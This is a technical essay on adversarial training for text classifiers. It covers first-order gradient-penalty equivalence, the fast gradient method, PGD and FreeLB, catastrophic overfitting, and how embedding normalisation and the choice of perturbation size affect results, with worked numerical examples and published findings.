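To first order, minimising the adversarial loss is the same as minimising the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the length of its gradient g. Lyu and colleagues base their paper on this equivalence. The penalty, weighted by ε, discourages parameters for which a small shift in the embeddings would raise the loss a lot. If the perturbation is bounded in another norm, the penalty is ε times the dual norm of g.

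Most text models train on clean and perturbed text together, which halves the relative weight:

L(s) + L(s + r) ≈ 2 [L(s) + (ε/2)‖g‖₂]

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) state this result in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* for the average of the two losses, which Yasunaga and colleagues use as their objective. Miyato and colleagues use the sum, which is twice the average, so the balance between loss and penalty is the same.

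Unlike weight decay, which shrinks the weights whatever the model predicts, the penalty depends on the model's prediction. In logistic regression the length of g is (1 − p)‖w‖₂, so the penalty gets smaller as the model becomes confident of the correct label. The exact adversarial loss, log(1 + e^(−z + ε‖w‖₂)), shows the same effect. In the two-word example, where ε‖w‖₂ is 2.5, the perturbation adds 1.39 to the loss at a logit of 1 but only 0.03 at a logit of 6.

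Goodfellow and colleagues got good results on handwritten digits from adversarial training with ε = 0.25 under the max norm. When they instead used L1 weight decay on the first layer, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong and left the model with more than 5% error on its own training data.

One can also penalise the gradient directly, as Drucker and LeCun did in 1991. The parameter update then needs the derivative of g with respect to θ, so the program has to backpropagate through a backpropagation. Finlay and Oberman avoid this with a finite difference. With d = g/‖g‖₂ and a small step h,

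‖g‖₂ ≈ [L(s + hd) − L(s)]/h

and they penalise the square of the right-hand side. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, with about 50% more training time than ordinary training.

The fast gradient method is the same calculation with h = ε. The adversarial loss equals the clean loss plus ε times the finite-difference estimate of ‖g‖₂. ε therefore sets both the weight of the penalty and the distance over which the slope is measured, whereas Finlay and Oberman's method has a separate setting for each. In the two-word example, the average slope over a distance of 0.5 is 2.78, compared with 1.345 at the starting point. At this size, the fast gradient method penalises more than the local gradient because the loss gets steeper along the step.

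The method divides by ‖g‖₂ because r is confined to a ball of fixed radius. If the attacker could instead choose any length, but ‖r‖₂²/(2δ) were subtracted from the linearised loss, with δ a positive constant, the best choice would be r = δg. The perturbation would then be longer for texts with steeper losses, and the resulting penalty on the gradient would be (δ/2)‖g‖₂². Finlay and Oberman prefer this version because a fixed radius can miss an adversarial example that lies just outside it.

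Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the equivalence experimentally, which they say Lyu and colleagues had not done. They trained convolutional networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained some with a gradient penalty, some on one-step adversarial examples, and some on examples from projected gradient descent (PGD), the multi-step method. For each network they recorded its accuracy, its average gradient norm, and how often an attack could change the predicted class by altering each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range.

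The curves of these quantities against regularisation strength were almost the same for gradient penalties and one-step training. PGD training gave a similar trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. Penalising the L1 norm of the gradient gave nearly the same results as penalising the L2 norm at a rescaled strength, because the two norms were almost proportional across the trained networks. This is good evidence that the first-order term explains most of what training on small perturbations does to an image classifier. It is weaker evidence about text, where inputs and architectures differ and the perturbations may be relatively larger.

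They also found that, during training, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images. The penalty acts only at the training examples, so a model can be flat there and steep elsewhere.

### How wrong the linear estimate can be

The error of the linear estimate depends on how fast the gradient changes. Let C be the most that the gradient can change per unit of distance inside the ball. For a smooth loss, C is the largest curvature, meaning the largest size of any eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. Taylor's theorem then gives

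|L(s + r) − L(s) − g · r| ≤ ½Cε²

for every r in the ball. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) relies on a bound of this kind to justify the first-order loss when perturbations are small.

The same bound limits how far the method can fall short of the true worst perturbation. No point in the ball has a loss above L(s) + ε‖g‖₂ + ½Cε², and the point the method chooses has a loss of at least L(s) + ε‖g‖₂ − ½Cε². The shortfall is therefore at most Cε², and halving ε cuts this limit to a quarter or less. The linear rise ε‖g‖₂ only halves, so the approximation also improves in relative terms.

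In the two-word example, the curvature is p(1 − p)‖w‖₂², which peaks at 25/4 = 6.25 where p = ½. The estimate's error is therefore at most ½ × 6.25 × 0.25 = 0.78, and the actual error is 0.72. Reducing ε from 0.5 to 0.05 cuts the share of the rise that the estimate misses from 52% to 9%. Adding the second-order term at ε = 0.5 raises the estimate from 0.986 to 1.600, close to the true 1.701.

Such errors also affect estimates of how large a perturbation must be to change a prediction. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) estimates the minimum length by dividing the necessary rise in loss by the length of the gradient. The two-word model changes its prediction when the logit reaches 0, where the loss is 0.693. The formula gives (0.693 − 0.313)/1.345 = 0.28, but a perturbation of length 0.2 is enough.

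However, adversarial training uses the estimated loss only to choose r, then computes the actual loss at s + r in the second forward pass. Underestimating the rise in loss therefore does no harm if r points in the right direction. In the example, the bound allows the loss at s + r to be up to 1.56 below the loss under the worst perturbation, but the actual shortfall is zero because all the curvature lies along the gradient.

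With a third class, the direction can be badly wrong even in a linear model. Suppose the correct class has a score of 0 and the two wrong classes have scores of x + 0.1u and −x + 0.1u, where x and u are two numbers in the embeddings. At x = u = 0, every class has probability ⅓ and the loss is 1.10. Raising x raises one wrong score as much as it lowers the other, so the gradient with respect to x is zero. (In the label-free version of the method, the objective has zero gradient in every direction at r = 0.) The gradient with respect to u is small but positive, so the method puts the whole perturbation into u. With ε = 2, this raises the loss to 1.24, while moving x by 2 in either direction would raise it to 2.14.

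For ReLU networks the gradient can jump, so C may have no finite value. Finlay and Oberman replace ½Cε² by a quantity they call the modulus of continuity, ω(ε): the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear estimate, over all inputs and all perturbations up to size ε. The bound becomes

L(s + r) ≤ L(s) + ε‖g‖₂ + ω(ε)

We can compute ω(ε) exactly only for the simplest networks. Finlay and Oberman sample it over batches of data and extrapolate to an extreme value, so in practice the bound is an estimate and isn't guaranteed to hold.

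A small gradient therefore protects a model only if ω(ε) is small too. A ReLU network can be almost flat at s but rise steeply a short distance away, and the gradient at s does not reflect that rise. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) reports that gradient penalties and fast gradient training give too little protection against iterative attacks, which recompute the gradient at each step.

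## How close does one step come, and do more steps help?

The fast gradient method can miss most of the possible rise in loss. Suppose that only two of the embedding numbers matter, and that changing them by r₁ and r₂ raises the loss by

r₁ + 10 · ReLU(r₂ − 0.1)

The ReLU outputs zero until r₂ reaches 0.1, so the gradient at r = 0 is (1, 0). With ε = 0.5, the method moves to (0.5, 0) and raises the loss by 0.5. The worst perturbation in the ball is about (0.05, 0.50), which raises the loss by 4.02, about eight times as much.

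The usual way to find cases where one step falls well short is to take more steps, recomputing the gradient at each one, and see whether they reach a much higher loss.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard longer search. Despite its name, it climbs when the aim is to raise the loss. For the L2 norm, each step replaces r by

Π( r + η g(r)/‖g(r)‖₂ )

where g(r) is the gradient at s + r, η is the step size and Π is the projection. The projection leaves r alone if its length is at most ε and otherwise shrinks it to length ε. Under the max norm, it clips each number to the range from −ε to ε. A single step of size ε from r = 0 is the fast gradient method.

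More steps alone don't solve the example above. With η = 0.2, PGD from zero moves to (0.2, 0), (0.4, 0) and (0.5, 0), then stays there however long it runs, because the gradient is (1, 0) all along the path. Starting from (0, 0.2), where the ReLU is on, the gain is 1.0 at first, 3.01 after one step and 4.02 after two. This is why careful evaluations run PGD from several random points and keep the highest loss. About 37% of the disc lies beyond r₂ = 0.1, so the chance that ten random starts all fail is about 1%.

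Random starts help much less in high dimensions. In a film review with 61,000 embedding numbers, a random perturbation of length ε typically changes each number by about 0.004ε. The ReLU in the example switches on at 0.2ε, about 50 times as far, so practically no random start would switch it on.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, derive a condition for the worst perturbation when the loss is convex in the ball:

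r = ε g(r)/‖g(r)‖₂

The fast gradient method is the first round of solving this equation by repeated substitution, starting from r = 0. If the gradient at s + r points the same way as the gradient at s, the first round already gives a solution, but it may not be the best one. In the example, both (0.5, 0) and the true maximum satisfy the equation.

### FreeLB

Adversarial training with K-step PGD takes K backward passes to build the perturbation and one more to update the model. Each of the first K passes could also supply a gradient for the parameters with almost no extra computation, but PGD training discards it. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), short for "free large-batch", uses these gradients.

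1. Start from a random r, with each number drawn evenly between −ε/√D and ε/√D.
2. Run the model on s + r and backpropagate to both the parameters and the embeddings.
3. Add 1/K of the parameter gradient to a running total.
4. Use the embedding gradient to take one PGD step.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are K parameter gradients in the total, then update the model once.

FreeLB averages the parameter gradients from K perturbed copies of the text, as if the batch were K times as large. It takes K backward passes instead of K + 1 and never trains on the perturbation that the last step produces.

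Zhu and colleagues' method has no separate clean loss, but its random start plays a similar role. The start's length is about 0.58ε, but a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so it barely changes the loss to first order. With K = 2, half the update comes from this nearly harmless perturbation and half from a perturbation after one gradient step, which is close to how Miyato and colleagues combined clean and adversarial losses. Zhu and colleagues used K = 2 on four of their tasks and K = 3 on four others, so the models trained on perturbations at most two gradient steps from the start, and we can't learn much about long searches from their results.

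They also had to account for dropout, which switches off a random set of units in each pass. If the set changes between passes, a gradient computed on one network is used to perturb the input of a slightly different one. They kept the same set for all K passes over a text, which raised the median score on one task from 69.31 to 71.12 and on another from 87.14 to 88.13. The fast gradient method has the same problem because it uses two forward passes.

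Researchers still use FreeLB as a baseline. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) runs it with three steps and radii from 0.15 to 0.6, close to the original settings.

### One step and many steps in text models

Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, compared one-step and multi-step perturbations in BERT, a transformer pre-trained on large amounts of text and then fine-tuned for particular tasks. They built both kinds for each of 1,000 test reviews from IMDB, a film review dataset. The two had the same sign in over 90% of dimensions, both in a BERT model with ordinary fine-tuning and in one trained with PGD, where the agreement was higher.

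If the entries of the two perturbations are roughly normally distributed, 90% sign agreement corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, or a cosine of 0.95. On a linear loss, one step would then raise the loss 95% as much as the multi-step direction does. But sign agreement doesn't account for the sizes of the entries. If we add 0.01r₂ to the loss in the opening example, the one-step perturbation and the worst one have the same sign in both entries, yet the one-step perturbation still raises the loss by only 0.50, while the worst one raises it by 4.03.

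Some agreement is also expected because a multi-step perturbation is a sum of steps, and the first is roughly the one-step perturbation. With five steps, the number Yang and colleagues used for PGD training, completely unrelated gradients would still produce about 65% agreement, again assuming normal entries. So 90% is well above chance, but the relevant chance level is probably higher than 50%. The losses at the two perturbations would be more informative than the signs, but Yang and colleagues don't report them.

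They also compared the same review's perturbations in successive epochs (full passes through the training data) of one-step training. The signs agreed in 77% to 97% of dimensions, so an epoch of training can change the direction at least as much as the extra steps do.

Zhu and colleagues compared the losses that PGD reached from 100 random starting points on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. They set ε to 1% of the input's norm and used a step size of 0.005. The runs reached almost the same loss, whether or not the model was trained with FreeLB, which suggests that PGD's result at this radius depends little on the starting point. That result may still not be the maximum, because in so many dimensions all 100 starts could miss the same narrow, steep region. The experiment also doesn't show how much of that loss a single step would have reached.

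### Scores and loss increases with FreeLB

On GLUE, a collection of nine language understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the overall test score of the smaller version of BERT from 78.3 to 79.4. The score on RTE, a small task about whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 66.4 to 70.1, but sentiment classification rose only from 93.5 to 93.6, and both scores on the paraphrase task MRPC fell. RoBERTa's overall score rose from 88.5 to 88.8 with an ensemble of seven models per task.

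Zhu and colleagues also compared FreeLB with PGD, using the same step sizes and numbers of steps, and report that FreeLB was consistently better on the held-out development sets. The difference could be small, as on a duplicate-question task, where the median accuracy over five random seeds was 92.60% with FreeLB (standard deviation 0.03) and 92.49% with PGD (standard deviation 0.07).

To see how flat the loss had become, they ran 2,000 steps of PGD on sentences that every model classified correctly. They chose a radius for each sentence so that the FreeLB model classified it correctly throughout the search. The table gives the results for three tasks, including CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The losses are medians, in ten-thousandths.

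| Task | Training | Score | Clean loss | Largest loss increase found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Ordinary | 86.69 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| RTE | PGD | 87.41 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| RTE | FreeLB | 89.21 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| CoLA | Ordinary | 69.91 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| CoLA | PGD | 70.84 | 436.1 | 128.2 |
| CoLA | FreeLB | 71.40 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| MRPC | Ordinary | 91.67 | 19 | 102 |
| MRPC | PGD | 91.17 | 54 | 57 |
| MRPC | FreeLB | 91.17 | 27 | 36 |

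FreeLB had the smallest increase in loss on all three tasks, even when the radii were chosen to suit the PGD model instead. A flatter loss did not always mean a better score, since both kinds of adversarial training scored below ordinary training on MRPC.

The PGD result on CoLA is surprising because the loss rose 21 times as much as after ordinary training. This seems to be mostly because the PGD model was less confident, and a less confident model's loss rises more for the same change in its logit. Its clean loss was more than 80 times as high as the ordinary model's, which corresponds to a probability of about 96% for the right answer instead of 99.95%. The medians imply that the logit dropped by about 0.26 for the PGD model, 0.78 for the ordinary one and 0.18 for FreeLB. This calculation is rough because the two medians may come from different sentences, but it suggests that PGD training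 did make the logit less sensitive. It doesn't explain why the PGD model's clean loss was so high.

The medians also don't show the long tail of large increases in loss. For the ordinary CoLA model, the standard deviation of the increase was about 1.3, over 2,000 times the median, so the loss must have risen by far more than the median for some sentences. Those sentences would matter most if the aim were defence.

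### Do the extra steps earn their cost?

Few experiments on text change only the number of steps. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) increased the number of steps in FreeLB and also removed the limit on the perturbation's length. This improved accuracy both on clean text and under attack, including a 0.6% gain on clean text from a news classification dataset. But without that limit, more steps also make the perturbation larger, so the improvement may come from its size.

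Zhu and colleagues held the total movement fixed and compared plain FreeLB with YOPO, which adds extra steps between full passes. These steps need less computation because they recompute only the first part of the network. With three full passes and either two or three smaller steps after each, YOPO scored 87.05 on RTE, against 88.13 for FreeLB. On CoLA it scored 70.40 with two steps and 69.91 with three, against 71.12. These results give no sign that finer steps help, but the differences are not conclusive with five seeds and standard deviations of up to 1.4, and YOPO's extra steps use an outdated gradient from the upper layers.

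Training time is a stronger argument for one step. Yang and colleagues trained with one step for 30 epochs in about the time five-step PGD takes for 10 epochs, and their models were more accurate under attacks that change the text. But they also changed the starting point of the perturbation and took the PGD results from earlier work, so the difference in accuracy may not come from the number of steps. In a preliminary test on a language model, *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) found that one-step and multi-step training gave similar robustness.

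### Local linearity in image classifiers

Researchers have studied the path from an input to its one-step adversarial example much more closely for images than for text. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a way to find every point on a line where a ReLU network passes from one linear region to another. They applied this method to lines between images and their fast gradient sign examples, and found that the lines crossed many regions. In one normally trained network, the median line crossed 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a line in a random direction.

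The tangent plane can still be a good approximation across many regions if the gradient is nearly the same in all of them, so they also measured how much the gradient changed. On average, the gradient along the path differed from the gradient at the image by more than 250%. They concluded that the tangent plane is a poor approximation along the path, contrary to the linear explanation of adversarial examples that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed.

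However, an error of 250% does not necessarily mean that the fast gradient method chose the wrong direction. The error would be the same if the gradient became 3.5 times as long without turning. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that adversarial training made networks more linear, with up to five times fewer linear regions along the same distance, so one step may be a better approximation in models trained this way.

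Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, define gradient alignment as the average cosine between the gradient at an input and the gradient at a random point in the norm ball around it. This compares the gradients' directions and ignores their lengths. Alignment is 1 if the loss is linear in the ball, and about 0 if the gradients are at right angles. They trained an 18-layer image network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 with fast gradient sign examples that changed each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. For the first 20 or so epochs, alignment was high, and the average loss under PGD, which takes many steps, was never more than 5% above the loss under one step.

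### Catastrophic overfitting

Around epoch 23, the approximation failed within a single epoch. The network's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%, while its accuracy on one-step examples rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that the network overfits to the weaker attack, not to the training images. Raghunathan and colleagues warned of this risk, in which the training loss falls because the attack misses adversarial examples.

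Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the failure in a network with one layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise, so a tiny random change to the image switched many ReLUs. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't find individual filters responsible in deeper networks. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) showed in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* that the data can matter too. They induced the collapse by modifying ordinary image datasets to include features that help a network classify images but are not enough to make it robust.

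Accuracy on clean images does not reveal whether one-step training has failed. Wong and colleagues trained networks with one step from zero, and these classified 85.18% of clean images correctly but none under PGD. Starting the step from a random point in the ball gave 85.32% on clean images and 44.01% under PGD. Increasing the step size from 8/255 to 10/255 raised accuracy under PGD to 46.06%, but at 16/255 it fell to zero again. Training with seven PGD steps took more than five times as long but gave 50.69% under PGD, so the extra steps did help for defence in images.

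Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random starts work because a random start followed by clipping makes the average perturbation shorter, and the linear approximation is better over shorter distances. Wong and colleagues had thought that random starts worked by making the training examples more varied. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, reducing an ordinary one-step perturbation from 8/255 to 7/255, with no randomness, worked about as well as the random start when they also stopped training early (45.35% against 45.60%). Random starts failed in the same paper's tests at a radius of 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that random starts only delay the collapse, from the 20th epoch to the 70th.

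One stronger remedy, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, is a penalty for poor gradient alignment, which prevented the collapse but made training about three times as slow as with one step alone. Another, from De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues in *Make Some Noise* (2022), is to use stronger noise without clipping, which they reported avoided the collapse without a similar slowdown. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) finds that this method also fails at larger radii. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw two-step PGD collapse as well, though at larger radii than one-step training.

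### Would it happen with the L2 norm?

Almost all of these experiments use the max norm, whereas perturbations in text models are mostly measured in L2. Mehouachi and Jabari describe catastrophic overfitting as mainly a max-norm problem. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training collapsed with a max-norm radius of 8/255 but stayed stable with an L2 radius of 32/255.

That comparison changes the length of the perturbation as well as the norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 length of 1.74, about 14 times the L2 radius in the stable run. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the error of the linear approximation depends strongly on L2 length even when the max norm stays fixed, so the L2 norm may be safer mainly because people use it with shorter perturbations.

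### Has it happened in text?

Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report a sudden collapse of this kind. The closest result is a fall in robustness on IMDB when Yang and colleagues trained for 40 epochs instead of 30. They call it overfitting and suggest that the perturbations had become too similar from one epoch to the next. The result is weak evidence either way, because the fall was small and they measured it with an attack that replaces words, not with PGD on the embeddings.

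The problem may be rarer in text because the perturbations usually have limited L2 length, fine-tuning is often short, and many methods keep the clean loss in the objective. It doesn't always occur in images either, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse on ImageNet at radii of 2/255 and 4/255. But the image results also show that clean accuracy can look normal after a complete collapse. People who use the fast gradient method as a regulariser mostly report accuracy on clean text, so a text model could have failed in this way without anyone noticing.

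During training, one can periodically take a small batch of texts and compare the loss under the one-step perturbation with the loss under ten or more steps of PGD, using the same ε and dropout mask. A ratio close to 1 means that PGD raises the loss little more than one step does. If the gap suddenly widens while the one-step loss falls, the model is probably overfitting to the one-step attack. Gradient alignment on the same batch should drop at the same time. Running ten PGD steps on one batch after every hundred updates would add only about 5% to the computation of one-step training.

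Wong and colleagues used a similar check, measuring accuracy under PGD on a small batch of training images and stopping when that accuracy collapsed. This preserved 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but ending training early limited accuracy on clean images to 71.14%. It may be better to continue with a smaller ε or to switch to PGD for a few batches. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tried switching to PGD on images, and one-step training recovered each time the overfitting appeared.

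## How large should the perturbation be, and why normalise the embeddings?

The size of a perturbation matters only relative to the embeddings it changes. Moving an embedding by 0.5 is a large change if the embedding has length 1 and a negligible one if it has length 100. Training can therefore lower the adversarial loss simply by making the embeddings longer, so that a perturbation of fixed size changes them relatively less.

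### The loophole

In the earlier two-word logistic regression, with weights (1, 2, 2, 4), a logit of 1 and ε = 0.5, we can multiply every embedding by 10 and divide every weight by 10 without changing the logit of any text. The predictions and the clean loss therefore stay the same. But the length of the weight vector falls from 5 to 0.5, so the worst perturbation lowers the logit by 0.25 instead of 2.5. The adversarial loss drops from 1.701 to 0.387, close to the clean loss of 0.313.

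Miyato and colleagues call this a pathological solution. Goodfellow and colleagues saw very large hidden activations in image networks, which come from the same problem in a later layer. Perturbing hidden layers worked about as well as perturbing the input when the hidden units saturated, meaning their outputs levelled off. Rotating the hidden vector by a small angle also avoided the problem, because the angle does not shrink as the vector gets longer. However, rotation regularised the network much less.

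Something similar may happen with a language model's output embeddings, which the model multiplies with its last hidden vector h to score each possible next word. *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training* (2019) perturbs these embeddings. The worst perturbation of length ε lowers the correct word's score by ε‖h‖. When the gradient passed through that term, the training error diverged within a few epochs. One possible reason is that training can reduce the term by shortening h, and compensate by lengthening the output embeddings.

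### Normalising by word frequency

Miyato and colleagues closed the loophole by replacing each embedding v_k with

v̄_k = (v_k − E(v)) / √Var(v)

E(v) = Σⱼ fⱼ vⱼ

Var(v) = Σⱼ fⱼ (vⱼ − E(v))²

where fⱼ is the frequency of word j in the training texts, as a share of all words. The formula applies to each coordinate separately. A word drawn at random from the training texts then has mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. Multiplying all the embeddings by 10 has no effect on v̄_k, because the factor cancels.

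The frequencies matter because a few common words make up much of any text. Suppose a vocabulary has 10,000 words and 100 of them account for half of all text. In one coordinate, the rare words are at 0 and the common ones are split equally between 10 and −10. The unweighted variance is 1, so a normalisation without frequencies would leave the common words at 10 and −10. The weighted variance is 50, and dividing by its square root brings them to 1.41 and −1.41.

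Rare words can still have embeddings with large norms after normalisation. A word that makes up one in a million of the training words could have a coordinate near 1,000. Perturbations would hardly affect it, but it occurs too rarely to lower the average loss much.

The model can still shrink the weights of its first layer. This reduces the effect of the perturbation, but it equally reduces the effect of replacing one word with another, so the clean loss rises if the predictions depend on differences between those words. Regularisation is supposed to create this trade-off.

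The program has to repeat the normalisation as training changes the embeddings. Google's *research/adversarial_text/layers.py* (2017), part of the code released for the method, does this in the embedding layer and adds 10⁻⁶ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Yasunaga and colleagues normalise the embeddings every time they feed them to their tagger. They also normalise the embeddings of the model they compare against, so normalisation alone can't explain their gains. If a program normalises only once, before training, the embeddings can again grow relative to the perturbation. Their average length then keeps increasing while the adversarial loss approaches the clean loss.

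### Models without this normalisation

Zhu and colleagues do not normalise the embeddings in FreeLB. BERT and RoBERTa apply layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at each position to a standard mean and variance, but only after FreeLB has added the perturbation r. If all the embeddings became ten times as long, layer normalisation would cancel the factor and r would have a tenth of its former effect. Layer normalisation therefore makes it easier for training to weaken the perturbation by lengthening the embeddings, because no later weight has to change.

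The embeddings probably don't grow much during fine-tuning because pre-training has already set their lengths, and fine-tuning runs for only a few epochs at a low learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁶ on the paraphrase task MRPC). This is an inference, since Zhu and colleagues don't report how the lengths changed, and it would not hold for a model trained from scratch.

Even if the embeddings hardly grow, their lengths differ among words and models. *DeBERTa* (2020), which introduced a transformer of that name, reports that this variation increases in models with billions of parameters and makes adversarial training unstable. The paper therefore normalises the word embeddings before perturbing them. This substantially improved the fine-tuned models, with larger gains for larger models. However, the paper used the technique only for its 1.5-billion-parameter model on the SuperGLUE language tasks and left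 a fuller study for later.

*Word Embedding Perturbation for Sentence Classification* (2018) avoids the loophole differently. It multiplies every embedding number by a factor that starts at 1, and perturbs the factors:

e = 1 + σ g_e/‖g_e‖

Here σ is the size of the perturbation and g_e is the gradient of the loss with respect to the factors that multiply the embedding entries. For the same change in its factor, an entry of 10 moves ten times as far as an entry of 1. Embeddings with larger norms therefore have no advantage, but an entry that is exactly 0 can't move at all.

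Freezing the embedding table also works. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of parameters, usually does this anyway.

### A fixed ε or one that grows with the text

After normalisation, each of the D numbers in s has an average square of 1, so the squared length of s averages D and its typical length is √D. An average film review has 239 words with 256 numbers each, so the typical length of s is √61,184, or about 247. Miyato and colleagues report that ε = 5, about 2% of that length, worked very well on these reviews. They used the same ε for every text in a dataset, so the relative change is larger for shorter reviews.

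Yasunaga and colleagues made the size proportional instead:

ε = α√D

The size of the perturbation is then always a fraction α of the typical norm of s. This rule was meant to suit sentences of any length and to cover character embeddings, which add more dimensions to s. The table compares the two rules for 256-dimensional embeddings.

| Words in the text | Typical length of s | ε = 5 as a share of it | ε for α = 0.02 |
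|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72 | 7.0% | 1.4 |
| 50 | 113 | 4.4% | 2.3 |
| 239 | 247 | 2.0% | 4.9 |
| 800 | 453 | 1.1% | 9.1 |

The proportional rule suits tagging well because every word has its own label. The gradient therefore spreads over the whole sentence, and the rule moves the average word equally far in short and long sentences. In sentiment classification, a few words may decide the label however long the review is. Most of the perturbation then goes to those words, and the proportional rule would move them further in a long review only because it contains more filler. A fixed ε may be better for this task. Yasunaga and colleagues did not test the two rules against each other.

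D is easy to misread. *Adversarial training for multi-context joint entity and relation extraction* (Bekoulis, Deleu and colleagues, 2018) uses the formula for a model that finds names and the relations between them, but describes D as "the dimension of the embeddings". If that means the dimension of one word's embedding, every sentence gets the same ε. The paper also doesn't mention normalising the embeddings, and without normalisation α is no longer a share of the length of s.

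A fixed max-norm radius ε already follows the proportional rule, because changing each of D numbers by ε gives an L2 length of ε√D. Comparing it with a fixed L2 radius therefore partly compares how the perturbation's size grows with sentence length. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) tested the L1, L2 and max norms at a range of sizes in parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and a max norm of 0.0001 did best. For a sentence of 15 tokens with 768 numbers each, that is an L2 length of only 0.011.

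### How results change with size

Yasunaga and colleagues chose α for each dataset from 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, using accuracy on held-out text. They used 0.01 for English newspaper text and for Spanish, and 0.05 for everything else. Miyato and colleagues' ε = 5 falls between these two values, corresponding to α = 0.02 for an average review. Bekoulis and colleagues chose from values between 0.0001 and 0.05, after larger ones consistently lowered performance in early experiments.

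Yasunaga and colleagues also measured how α affects the embeddings. They grouped the English test words by part of speech and computed the average cosine similarity within each group. A higher average means words with the same part of speech have more similar embeddings.

| α | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 (no perturbation) | 0.422 |
| 0.001 | 0.423 |
| 0.01 | 0.424 |
| 0.05 | 0.429 |
| 0.1 | 0.436 |
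| 0.5 | 0.429 |

The groups were tightest at α = 0.1, ten times the value that gave the best tagging on this dataset. The researchers suggest that embeddings can adapt to large perturbations during training, while the tagger receives a sentence whose meaning may have changed. But the differences are small. Ordinary training had already raised the similarity from 0.359 to 0.422, and adversarial training at α = 0.01 added only 0.002, so tighter groups are unlikely to be the main reason tagging improved.

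Yang and colleagues trained one-step BERT models with seven values of ε from 0.1 to 1.0 on film reviews, news articles (AGNEWS) and QNLI, the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question. Accuracy on clean text was almost constant up to ε = 0.4 and then fell on all three, most of all on QNLI. Accuracy against TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with similar ones, was highest at ε = 0.2 and declined significantly for larger values. Even the worst of the seven values gave better accuracy under attack than the other defences they compared.

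A QNLI example averages 42 words and a film review 268, so the same ε is about 2.5 times as large for QNLI relative to the norm of s. That may explain some of the drop, but the news articles average only 40 words and accuracy on them fell less. Yang and colleagues also trained on perturbed text alone. Including the clean loss in the objective might have preserved clean accuracy at a larger ε.

Their best value of 0.2 is not directly comparable with Miyato and colleagues' 5, because the two are in different units. If BERT's 768-dimensional embeddings were normalised, s would have a length of 454 for a 268-word review, and 0.2 would be a change of 0.04%. BERT's actual embeddings are far shorter, so the relative change is much larger. When taking an ε from a paper for an unnormalised model, it is better to measure the typical length of s and match the ratio of ε to that length than to copy the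 value.

Zhu and colleagues tuned FreeLB's ε separately for each task with the same RoBERTa model and chose values from 0.01 to 0.6. The random start has a length of about 0.58ε. Assuming it is roughly at right angles to the gradient, the gradient steps that follow are too short to reach the edge of the ε-ball on any of the eight GLUE tasks with listed settings, so ε mostly set the amount of random noise. The gradient steps covered a total distance of 0.05 to 0.2, which is a better figure than FreeLB's ε to compare with the ε of the fast gradient method.

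Performance falls at large perturbation sizes partly because the perturbation may change what the text means, so that the original label is no longer right. Two unrelated normalised 256-dimensional embeddings are typically √512, or about 22.6, apart. A perturbation of size ε = 5 applied entirely to one word would move its embedding about 22% of that distance.

The step can also overshoot. If the loss changes by 2t − t² after a move of length t along the gradient, it peaks at t = 1, returns to its starting value at t = 2, and is 1.25 below that value at t = 2.5. The fast gradient method always moves the full ε, so it can't stop at the peak. *Gradient-Based Adversarial Training on Transformer Networks for Detecting Check-Worthy Factual Claims* (2020) warns of this effect in BERT. During training, overshooting shows up as an adversarial loss below the clean loss for some texts, even with dropout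 off.

### Checking an implementation

Most programming mistakes leave the training running normally and merely weaken or distort the perturbation. A simple test catches many of them. Switch dropout off, choose a very small ε, and compute for a single text

[L(s + r) − L(s)] / (ε‖g‖₂)

The ratio should be close to 1. In the two-word example it is 1.09 at ε = 0.05 and approaches 1 as ε shrinks. A ratio near −1 means the sign is wrong, and a ratio well below 1 means r is too short or points the wrong way. Logging the actual length of r, the typical length of the embeddings and both losses during training also helps.

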